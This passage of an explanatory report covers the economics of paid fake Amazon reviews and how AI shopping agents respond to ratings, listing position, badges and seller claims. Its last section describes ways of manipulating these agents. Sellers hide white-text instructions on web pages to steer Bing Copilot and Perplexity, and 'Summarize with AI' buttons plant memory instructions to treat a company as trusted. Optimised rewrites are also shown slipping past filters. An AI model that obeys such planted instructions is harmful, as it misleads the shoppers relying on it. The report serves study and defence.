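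He and colleagues took 15 March as the middle of the purge. Their comparison group was products whose first Facebook post fell between two weeks before that date and one week after it. The 2021 draft has 74 of these products and 1,307 whose sellers began at other times. The later version in He's thesis has 78 and 1,412. They measured how each group's sales rank changed after the first post and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. They also controlled for lasting differences between products and for anything that affected all products in a given week.

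The test would fail if Amazon had singled out particular products, such as the worst ones, but it seems to have targeted reviewers instead. Of the reviewers who lost at least one review and had at least five in the researchers' data, 78% lost all their reviews. Among the affected products, 93% lost less than a fifth of their reviews. The comparison products were older than the others, had lower weekly ratings, and had an average of 235 reviews against 110. The researchers therefore matched the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews, which left 48 comparison products and 987 others.

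After matching, the purge had the effect required for the test. The comparison products showed no clear increase in their total number of reviews, while the other products gained about 10% more than the comparison products. Changes in prices, coupons and sponsored listings did not clearly differ between the groups.

The main result is a coefficient of −0.375 on the logarithm of sales rank. To turn it into a percentage, one raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to that power:

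e^(−0.375) ≈ 0.687

Products that kept their fake reviews therefore had a sales rank 31% lower than they would otherwise have had. The 2021 draft has 45.5% instead, which comes from reversing the sign:

e^(0.375) − 1 ≈ 0.455

If fake reviews move a product from rank 10,000 to rank 6,870, its rank number falls by 31%. The same gap is a 45.5% increase when measured from 6,870 back to 10,000. The draft describes a reduction, so 31% is the right conversion, and He's thesis gives that figure for the same coefficient. In the abstract of the published article, He and colleagues call the effect on sales large but don't give a number.

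A short summary of the research by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, gives a third figure, 16%, which is the improvement in sales rank a seller would have noticed. The comparison products' sales rank worsened by about 22% after their sellers began recruiting, as one would expect when sales are already slipping. The other products had to make up for that decline before they could gain anything, and they ended up with a rank 16% better than where they started. The 31% figure is larger because it measures the whole difference the fake reviews made, including the decline they offset.

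The estimate is imprecise because there are only 48 comparison products. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 14% to 45%. Changing the definition of the purge period or the way products were matched moved the central estimate only slightly, to between 28% and 31%.

The pandemic could have distorted the result, because the comparison sellers all started recruiting as it took hold in the United States. The researchers repeated the test with false purge dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later, and found no difference between the groups on either date. The later date fell in April 2020, when the pandemic was well under way, so the disruption alone is unlikely to explain the result.

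The comparison also improves on the simple count of units because sellers in both groups recruited people who had to buy the product first, so the paid purchases should largely cancel out. If the purge scared off some reviewers before they had bought anything, the purchases won't cancel fully and the estimate is somewhat too high. Some sellers had already begun recruiting before the first post that the research assistants found, which would make the measured effect too small.

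### From extra sales to profit

A better sales rank doesn't by itself show that fake reviews are profitable. In He and colleagues' data, a 23% fall in rank number went with a rise of about 25% in units sold. At that rate, a 31% fall would mean roughly a third more sales, or about five extra units a week for a product that would otherwise sell 16. This crude conversion allows a comparison with the break-even formula.

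The matched products had an average of about 125 reviews, so the extra 10% that survived the purge period comes to about a dozen reviews. Suppose a seller buys twelve and gains five organic sales a week:

- With the flimsy product's 40% margin, he needs 29 extra sales and recovers his money in about six weeks.
- With the solid product's 20% margin, he needs 97, which would take more than four months.
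- With a 65% margin, he needs about 11, which takes just over two weeks.

The solid product's seller would almost certainly lose money, since the boost doesn't last four months. The 65% margin looks safely profitable, and the flimsy product is a close call. He and colleagues present the purge as evidence that buying fake reviews is profitable, which seems right for sellers with high margins and doubtful for the others. (A typical product has far fewer than 125 reviews, so its seller may need to buy only a few.)

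Gandhi and colleagues estimated a similar effect on sales without using the purge. They used their model of demand to simulate the market with and without fake reviews, letting sellers adjust their prices. In the 2024 version, fake reviews raised unit sales by 25.4% and total profits by about 25% for the sellers who bought them, apparently before subtracting the cost of the reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises the 2025 version, reports a 27.2% rise in unit sales.

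The simulations and the purge test use products from the same Facebook groups, so they aren't fully independent. But they depend on different assumptions, and an increase of a quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate for these sellers.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that fake reviews inflated the products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. This is much larger than the rise of 0.11 because that figure covers only the change in new reviews during the first two weeks of a known campaign. The 0.7 figure compares a product's full rating with what it would be without any fake reviews, including those from earlier campaigns. A seller who has been buying reviews for months can therefore have a badly inflated rating even if the latest batch hardly changes it.

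### Punishment and other missing costs

The formula includes only the direct costs of a review, and He and colleagues note that it leaves out the risk of punishment. In principle, that risk is simple to add. If each fake review brings a probability p of a penalty worth L dollars, its expected cost rises by p × L. A 1% chance per review of losing a listing worth $1,000 would add $10 to the cost of each review, raising the break-even from 2.4 sales to 3.7 for the flimsy product and from 8.1 to 11.5 for the solid one.

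In 2020 that extra cost was probably close to zero for most sellers. He and colleagues didn't see Amazon ban sellers or remove products for manipulating ratings, and the products kept their search positions after Amazon had deleted many of their reviews. Deleting a review reduces its value because it can't persuade anyone else, but Amazon usually deleted reviews only after they had been up for weeks.

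Some failed attempts to buy a review cost the seller nothing. If the reviewer never posts, or Amazon's filter blocks her review, the seller owes her no refund. Unless she returns the humidifier, he has made an ordinary sale at full price.

The seller also bears other costs. Someone has to write the Facebook posts, answer messages and check that each review has gone up, and Gandhi and colleagues report that many sellers use brokers for this. A seller who leaves shipping and storage out of his production costs will underestimate his break-even point. Disappointed customers may leave bad reviews that hurt later sales.

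Each additional fake review also tends to be worth less as a campaign goes on. Ten more five-star reviews can make a big difference to a listing that has eight, but shoppers will hardly notice them on one that has 500. A seller may therefore profit from the first dozen fake reviews and lose money on later ones, even though each costs the same.

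## How AI shoppers respond to ratings, review counts and sellers' claims

Fake reviews work on Amazon because people respond to ratings, review counts and search positions. An AI shopper might ignore a difference of a tenth of a star or treat it as decisive. Researchers have measured how several models respond to such differences and to claims in sellers' listings.

### Stars and review counts in a mock shop

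The most detailed figures come from ACES, a randomised mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues. The model sees a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. The shop covers eight types of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. It has no product pages or review texts, so a model cannot check the average rating or the number of reviews.

The random changes were large enough to matter but small enough to look normal. A product with 4.5 stars could end up with anything from 4.1 to 4.9. Prices typically moved by up to about a third, and review counts often doubled or halved. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices, and Allouah and colleagues summarised them with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose among alternatives. It gives every listing a score:

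score = β₁ × rating + β₂ × ln(price) + β₃ × ln(number of reviews) + position + badges + the product's own appeal

The β's are coefficients estimated from the choices, and ln is the natural logarithm. The scores then give the probability that the model picks product j:

P(j) = exp(score of j) / [exp(score of 1) + … + exp(score of 8)]

The formula describes the pattern in an AI shopper's choices, much as it would for a crowd of human shoppers, but the AI shopper doesn't calculate the score itself. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the review count, going from 50 reviews to 100 has the same effect as going from 5,000 to 10,000. As with human shoppers, a dozen extra reviews therefore help a listing with few reviews far more than one with many.

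If Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raises that share to 15.4%. The coefficient on the rating is 4.913 for this model, so 0.1 stars adds 0.4913 to the product's score and multiplies its odds of being picked by e^0.4913, or about 1.63. A 10% share corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.63 gives odds of 0.182, which convert back to a share of 0.182/1.182, or 15.4%.

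The same coefficients show what the tenth of a star is worth in money. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient on the logarithm of price is −1.623. If the seller multiplies his price by λ, he uses up the whole gain when:

4.913 × 0.1 − 1.623 × ln λ = 0

λ = exp(0.4913 / 1.623) ≈ 1.35

The seller could charge 35% more and sell as often as before, so a $35 humidifier could sell for about $47. The first figure in each cell of the table is the new selection share of a product that the model used to pick 10% of the time, and the second is the price rise that would cancel the gain. The shares for doubled reviews and for the top row are calculated from the published coefficients.

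| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4%, +35% | 20.3%, +67% | 16.0%, +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9%, +19% | 15.6%, +37% | 13.6%, +17% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4%, +113% | 24.0%, +91% | 13.5%, +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3%, +92% | 19.9%, +65% | 42.6%, +138% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 respond almost equally to price, but GPT-4.1 gives more weight to star ratings and review counts. A higher rating or more reviews can therefore offset a larger price increase with GPT-4.1 than with Claude Sonnet 4.

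These effects are large for the kind of change that fake reviews produce. A typical product whose seller recruited reviewers on Facebook has 45 reviews and 4.4 stars. Twelve paid five-star reviews would bring it to 57 reviews and, on a simple average, about 4.5 stars. Based on the ACES coefficients, the two changes together would raise its selection share from 10% to about 17% with Claude Sonnet 4, 18% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23% with GPT-4.1.

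The logit formula may understate the effect of a tenth of a star among similar products. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight listings that were identical except that one had 0.1 more stars. The formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the better-rated listing about 19% of the time, GPT-4.1 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. They chose it 71%, 85% and 100% of the time, respectively. A small gap in ratings can decide the choice when nothing else differs, but it is one consideration among several when listings differ in many ways. Products whose sellers buy fake reviews tend to have many close substitutes, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

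The failures in that test are odd, since the better-rated product had no disadvantage. Some models didn't notice the difference in ratings. Others noticed it but dismissed it as a display error, or said they preferred the "standard" rating. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, missed the better listing 72% of the time, and the newer models were mostly better at noticing small advantages. Noticing them makes an AI shopper more useful when ratings are honest, but it also gives sellers more reason to buy an extra tenth of a star.

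### Position and badges

Fake reviews may also influence AI shoppers indirectly, by moving a product up the search results. Position strongly affected which products were picked in ACES. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and roughly five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

The best column differed by model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A seller therefore can't target one position that is best with all three models, but his product does better in the top row with each of them.

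Allouah and colleagues found that telling the models to disregard position hardly helped. They also replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, similar to what a store might send an agent through a product feed. The models still favoured products near the top, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring first place and Gemini 2.5 Flash third. So the bias doesn't come from how models process images, and agents that read feeds are likely to have it too.

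Amazon's "Overall Pick" badge, which marks a product as recommended, had the largest effect of all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen. Sellers can't award themselves the Overall Pick badge, but if Amazon's algorithm considers ratings and sales when assigning it, fake reviews could help a product earn it. Those reviews would then influence an AI shopper both directly and through the badge. ACES can't test this because it assigned badges at random.

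### Putting a price on a claim

A seller also controls the wording of his listing and can add "our best-selling model" for free. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that the natural way to test such a claim can be badly misleading. In that test, researchers show an AI shopper two equivalent products, add the claim to one and count how often the shopper chooses that one.

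In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between pairs of headphones with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. When one description ended with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o recommended that product every time. When the extra sentence was "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing", it did so 99% of the time. If persuasiveness were measured by how often the product was recommended, the serial number would score almost as high as the claim about 10,000 customers.

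The difference appears only when the persuasive sentence has to compete with something. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the product with the claim in steps, up to 26% above its rival's. GPT-4o dropped the headphones with the serial number once they cost about 2% more, but stayed with the best-seller until it cost about 13% more, or $17 on a $130 pair. They call this premium the claim's price-equivalent:

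price-equivalent = the smallest premium g at which S(g) ≤ ½

Here S(g) is the selection share of the product with the claim when it costs g per cent more than its matched rival. The definition uses one half because two equivalent products should each be chosen half the time if the claim has no effect. The claim appeared equally often on each product and in each position, so a preference for the first option couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the claim. The study ran 1,152 trials per model for each claim (six pairs of products, eight prices and 24 repetitions) and 113,472 trials in total, on headphones and coffee machines.

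The table gives the results for headphones. The last column shows how often, in a control test with no claims, a model picked a product that cost 10% more than an identical one.

| Model | "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" | "Best-selling", over 10,000 | "#1 best-selling", over 100,000 | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" | Picks the dearer twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
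| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 3.7% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 44% |

Scarcity claims, which are common in online selling, are worth almost nothing to any of these models. Counting how often a model picked each product would also have hidden this, because GPT-4o picked the nearly sold-out headphones 95% of the time at equal prices. Claude Sonnet picked them only 19% of the time, so the claim made it less likely to choose them.

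Win rates can even rank two claims in the wrong order. With GPT-4o, a listing that said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won only 72% of the time against a rival that stated the same fact as one in ten buyers returning it. The scarcity claim won 95% of the time, but its price-equivalent was only 1.6%, compared with 22% for the "9 out of 10" claim. Some of that 22% presumably comes from the negative wording on the rival's listing, which the seller wouldn't control in a real shop.

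The larger number may not be the cause of the striking jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, because the stronger sentence also adds the words "our best-selling model". This hardly matters to a seller, who can copy the whole sentence.

GPT-4o's response to a claim depended partly on whether the claim made sense for the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2% on a coffee machine, while "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth nearly 22%. The model could not check whether any expert had made the recommendation. Buecheler and colleagues assumed that every claim was true, but the model would have received the same text if a claim were false.

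A seller who measures price-equivalents can also use them to choose better claims. For each of five pairs of headphones, Buecheler and colleagues tested nine claims on GPT-4o, picked the best and tested it again. Its price-equivalent was 13 points higher than the average of the nine. This takes a few thousand short queries per product, which a seller could afford.

### How far to trust the price-equivalents

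A price-equivalent depends on both how strongly a claim affects a model's choices and how sensitive the model is to price. Nova Micro stayed with the best-seller even at more than double the price, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time. Price barely affected its choices, so even a modest response to a claim would produce a very high price-equivalent.

Claude Sonnet is so sensitive to price that a small premium outweighs even a claim that strongly affects its choices. At equal prices, it picked the product described as recommended by audio experts 75% of the time, but a price increase of only 1.6% was enough to offset the claim's effect.

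Claude Sonnet's figure of 1.8% for the claim about 10,000 customers is also less reliable than it looks. Buecheler and colleagues averaged the choices over all six pairs of headphones and then found the price at which the average fell to one half. When each pair is considered separately, the median price-equivalent was 10%, and the six values ranged from zero to more than 26%. Claude Sonnet still seems harder to persuade than GPT-4o, whose six values ranged from 10% to more than 26%, but the gap is much narrower than the figures of 1.8% and 12.9% suggest. For some products the claim worked well on both models, and a seller cares about the result for his own product.

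The wording of the request also matters. When Buecheler and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question in four different wordings, the price-equivalents of the strongest claims changed by up to about eight percentage points. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. For Jev, the mention of 10,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 2% when the listings were ordinary text and 11% when the same information was structured data. This difference could be important because stores increasingly send agents structured data, but it comes from a single unusual model.

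These figures are not directly comparable with those from ACES, so they don't show that a tenth of a star is worth several times as much as a claim of 10,000 customers. The products in ACES differ in brand, features and appearance, so a higher price reduces selection only mildly. A 10% price rise would reduce a product's selection share with Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to about 8.7%. In the price-equivalent audit, the two products are practically the same, so a 10% price difference nearly always decides the choice unless a claim outweighs it. The same claim could be worth much more among products that differ.

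### Differences between models and instructions

AI models differ in which products they favour, and an update can suddenly change a model's choices. While Allouah and colleagues were running their experiments, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the release favoured those in the top row. With the same listings, the Fitbit Versa's selection share fell by about 25 percentage points, and a different product became the most often selected in both office lamps and toilet paper. A seller who had tuned a listing to the preview might have had to redo that work.

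Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar variety using data on real Amazon sellers. They had small models choose among several sellers of the same product. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, while Mistral-Nemo gave more to sellers' ratings. A seller whose high rating comes partly from bought reviews would do better with Mistral-Nemo, and one with the lowest price would do better with the other two.

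On the other hand, models often choose the same product. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. When one agent selected a product, at least one other agent also selected it 73% of the time. Because only one other agent has to agree, this figure rises with the number of agents tested, and selection shares could still differ widely between agents. The result does suggest that a product selected by one assistant has a fair chance of being selected by others.

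A shopper's instructions can also change how much weight a model gives each factor. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. In ACES, a similar instruction made the models more sensitive to price and shrank the advantage of the "Overall Pick" badge.

Vague requests leave more to the model's default behaviour. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. Reading 200 reviews also takes time and computing power, so an agent that limits its effort may well rely on the average rating, which fake reviews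 distort.

### Comparisons with human shoppers

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how easily AI shoppers and human participants are swayed. If people were swayed just as easily, handing the choice to an AI shopper would change little. Their tool, ABxLab, alters a web page before the agent sees it, for example by changing a price or rating or adding a line of persuasion. They used it to test 17 models in a realistic online shop, in more than 80,000 experiments.

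The agents responded far more strongly than the people did to ratings, prices, product order and persuasive messages. The messages swayed agents even when the products were otherwise identical. Cherep and colleagues describe the models as following brittle rules of thumb. The agents treated a shopper's preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules.

The experiment itself may explain some of the gap between agents and people. A bored participant who clicks on whatever looks nice will seem immune to ratings, but might study them carefully before spending her own money. People also differ in taste, which dilutes the average effect of any one signal, while copies of one model make much the same choices every time. This difference in variation would carry over to real shops. If thousands of shoppers delegate to the same model, a small advantage that changes its choice once can change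 it in thousands of purchases.

In at least one comparison, AI shoppers look less suggestible than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 sessions with five models to field data on human shoppers. The models inspected more products than people did, and a low rank reduced a product's chance of inspection by less. The models were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a pattern absent from the human data.

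This finding concerns which products an AI shopper looks at, while ABxLab and ACES measure which one it picks, so the results can all be true. An AI shopper may be more likely than a person to read about a humidifier far down the page, yet still pick one it saw earlier. In ACES, a 1% price rise reduces sales of a product with a small share by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues call broadly similar to estimates for people. The evidence that AI shoppers are more sensitive than people to ratings and claims therefore comes mainly from ABxLab.

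### Newer models and a fake deal

Most of these figures describe models that assistants have since replaced. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the ACES models from 2025, and Allouah and colleagues left out the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models use. Their later poster names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and lists the same general tendencies, but gives no new coefficients. Models still favor cheaper, higher-rated and more reviewed products, and they differ in how they respond to position. The effects therefore probably run in the same direction in current models, but the effect of a tenth of a star may be much larger or smaller than the 28% to 67% that Allouah and colleagues measured.

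Most tests of current agents have not measured how they respond to ratings, review counts or sellers' claims. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents failed nearly half the time in shopping tests run by the payments company Visa, with those based on Gemini and Muse scoring highest. The failure rate is little help in judging how much sellers can influence agents, because an agent may be easy or hard to fool regardless of how well it handles orders.

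In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Claude Opus never bought it. If every model made the same number of runs, the other eight must have bought it about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus's result suggests that the weakness isn't inherent in AI shoppers, and that the choice of model can matter more to a shopper than any instruction she gives it.

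An AI shopper that resists an obviously fake deal may still trust fake reviews, because sellers work to make bought reviews look genuine. The fake-deal test can't show whether Claude Opus would distrust a humidifier with 4.6 stars and 212 plausible reviews, half of them paid for. ACES and the price-equivalent audit can't show this either, because their listings contained no individual reviews.

Researchers could test whether AI shoppers penalize products whose sellers are known to have recruited reviewers on Facebook by giving the models the full reviews of those products and of honest competitors' products. Until someone does, the ACES figures are best read as the value of a rating that the AI shopper believes.

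## Rewritten listings, planted content and hidden instructions

A fake review of a $25 product can cost the product's seller about $20. Text costs almost nothing to write, and AI shoppers respond to sellers' claims as well as to ratings, so sellers can try to influence them with text alone. The mildest method is to reword their own listings, which is lawful as long as the text stays truthful. At the other extreme, criminals copy a well-known shop and profit when a chatbot sends customers to the copy.

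### Rewriting the listing

Allouah and colleagues tested this kind of polishing in ACES. For each of the eight product types, an AI shopper chose 200 times among the same eight listings, shown in random positions. The researchers then picked one product that the AI shopper had chosen at least once and gave a second model, such as GPT-4.1, that product's listing and the selection shares of all eight products. The second model had to make the description more appealing to the AI shopper without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The AI shopper then chose another 200 times with the new description.

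One rewrite raised selection share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. About nine tenths of the total gain came from six of the 24 combinations of product type and AI shopper, in which selection share rose by between 9 and 24 points. In the other 18, selection share did not clearly change.

A seller should therefore expect most rewrites to have no effect and a few to have a large one. The six large gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because selecting the clearest results favors those inflated by chance. But a seller can generate twenty descriptions for pennies, test each on the model a few hundred times and keep the best, much as Buecheler and colleagues did with claims about headphones.

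The seller may not even need facts for the new description. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied a related market, where AI agents often choose software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from directories in which each provider describes its own tool. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a task and a pair of matched tools, and added praise with no checkable content to one tool's description. Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's selection share by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative raised it by 31 and 39 points, respectively.

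A verifiable specification did about as well as one superlative. In an earlier, exploratory test on several models, adding made-up statistics and endorsements to the praise lowered the selection share by 2 points. A seller may therefore gain as much from boasting, which is usually legal, as from lying. However, the tools had no prices. As with GPT-4o and the equally priced headphones, a large effect may be worth very little once the praised tool costs more.

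Wang did test praise against one real disadvantage, by giving the praised tool a limit that made it unfit for the task. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. When the limit was a number that was too low, praise raised the share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% with nano and from 0% to 21% with mini. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the tool could handle only 5 MB. Nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. If the same is true of products, praise would most help sellers whose products fall short on a number, such as a humidifier with too little capacity for the shopper's bedroom.

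### Stronger edits and the filters that catch them

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description in *GEO-BENCH*. A model read up to ten descriptions, mostly of products, and ranked them. The researchers edited one description, had the model rank the list again, and repeated this for 729 targets. To cancel out the model's preference for certain positions, they took each target's median rank over ten random orders. They measured success as:

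rank gain = (old rank − new rank) / (number of items − 1)

A gain of 1 means moving from last place to first. On a list of ten, a gain of 0.11 is one place.

They also tried filtering descriptions with an AI judge, which decided whether a description was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and with a list of 78 promotional words and phrases. Each filter wrongly flagged about 6% of the original descriptions. The table shows the results with the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B.

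| Edit | Rank gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by AI judge | Flagged by word list | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 74% | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 40% | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 74% | 19% | 0.022 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 0.043 |
| Summary written for AI readers | 0.079 | 15% | 18% | 39% | 0.046 |
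| Trial and error, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 44% | 0.054 |
| Trial and error, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 43% | 0.081 |
| Text computed from the model's weights (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 54% | 0.000 |

The first five edits took one request to GPT-4o-mini, which had no access to the ranking model. Some of these edits look harmless but could add false claims to a listing, because a model that has to add figures or quotations will probably make them up if the seller supplies none.

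Trial and error worked best. A second model generated additions to the description, tested them on the ranking model, and developed the most promising ones. This took an average of 74 rankings per product. The experiment used about 300 hours on graphics processors, or some 25 minutes per product, which a small seller could easily afford. The most technical methods, which need access to the ranking model's internal weights, gained the least and were the easiest to catch. This is bad for platforms because a seller with no expertise can use the methods that work.

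The two filters caught different edits. The judge missed most of the general improvements, including over 90% of those that reached first place, while the word list missed most of the added statistics. Using both filters removed most of the gain from rewriting but flagged 10% of the original descriptions. Even then, trial and error with Qwen kept nearly half its gain. A third filter, which looks for unnatural text, did not help against any of the edits that worked well, because they read more smoothly than the originals.

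These figures could be too high for current assistants, because Llama-3.1-8B is an old, small model and no method gained more than 0.1 with GPT-4o-mini as the ranking model. They could also be too low, because no edit in the benchmark was designed to get past the judge, and a determined seller could test text on a similar judge before posting it.

The measured gain also depends on the test. When Nimase and colleagues scored the texts from StealthRank's published pipeline under their shared procedure, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. A consultant selling GEO could likewise pick a flattering test, so a seller should be wary of before-and-after figures.

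Nimase and colleagues say that sellers already edit their descriptions to rise in AI rankings. It is hard to tell how many do, because a description rewritten for a model looks like ordinary copywriting.

### Planted articles and invented companies

A seller can also write pages outside the shop for general assistants to find, such as a ranking of humidifiers that puts his own first, or forum posts that praise it under another name. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had made up. This was easier than promoting a humidifier would be, since presumably no other page disputed the journalist's claim, while a planted page about the best humidifier has to compete with pages from magazines, shops and other sellers.

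In a test closer to shopping, the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two recommended it less often or with caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out, and its stated reason was that it couldn't verify the company. Newer models may be harder to fool this way, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

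Fractl skipped the hardest step by putting the company straight into the search results. A real seller must first use ordinary search optimisation to get his page ranked high enough for the assistant to read it. That optimisation probably accounts for most of the cost, since the writing is nearly free.

After that, being little known doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. In a second Fractl study, of 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries, 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Fractl has an interest in this result because it sells publicity to such brands, but the result fits the earlier evidence that unknown brands have the most to gain.

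### Hidden instructions

A seller can also try hiding instructions for the model in a web page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this on real AI search engines in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They built web pages for invented cameras and added a line of instructions in white text too small for a person to notice. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without the instructions and 59.4% with them. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%, so the hidden text made up for the invented cameras' lack of reputation.

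Without the instructions, Bing recommended both of two equally unknown cameras every time. With instructions promoting one of them, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as its rival, entirely because it recommended the rival less often.

The researchers had to tell Bing to look at their website, because pages for invented cameras don't rank well in ordinary searches. To check that this hadn't caused the result, they put an instruction in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which did rank well, and asked general questions about the laboratory. The instruction influenced both Bing and Perplexity, another AI search engine.

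An instruction can also sit on a different page from the product it promotes. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the product's own page. But in 80% of the successful attempts, Bing never mentioned the page that contained the instruction, so a seller who used an apparently unrelated blog could plausibly deny involvement.

Some of the attacks contained no instruction at all. In tests where a model chose between plugins, Nestaas and colleagues found that wildly exaggerated claims were enough, although ordinary praise was not. A filter that looks only for commands would miss these. (Wang's models did respond to ordinary praise, but they had to choose one of two nearly identical tools.)

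The search engines in these experiments date from 2024, and Microsoft began adding protections after the researchers reported the problem. But companies have kept trying. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a version that uses the assistant's memory. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

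Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct attempts to plant a memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries. They did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether any company sold more as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

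The count probably misses many buttons, because it includes only links sent by email. But it provides little evidence about sellers of humidifiers, because the industries that the researchers name include finance, health, legal services, software, marketing agencies and recipe sites, and many of the requests sought citations rather than purchases. A memory also affects only the person who clicked, whereas hidden text on a well-ranked page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

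The companies were all legitimate businesses, and one was a security firm, so fear of embarrassment evidently doesn't stop every legitimate company from using hidden instructions. Perhaps their marketing staff regard the button as ordinary search optimisation, which is how the makers of the tools present it. In at least this part of the GEO trade, a company can start for free. One free software package includes ready-made code for such buttons, and its promoters promise to "build presence in AI memory". Website plugins also provide the buttons.

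### Machine-written reviews

Sellers can now also use language models to write fake reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell machine-written product reviews from real ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and leading language models did as badly or worse.

People and models made different mistakes. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones, which helps anyone who posts them about a rival. Models tended to believe that reviews were real and relied on superficial features such as length. This suggests that an assistant reading a humidifier's reviews would mostly believe them. It might do better by checking when the reviews arrived instead of judging their wording.

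The study uses "fake" to mean "machine-written", which isn't quite the same as "paid for". An honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, and the reviewers in the Facebook groups of 2019 and 2020 presumably wrote their own praise. Still, if machine-written reviews pass for real ones, sellers can fake reviews without hiring good writers.

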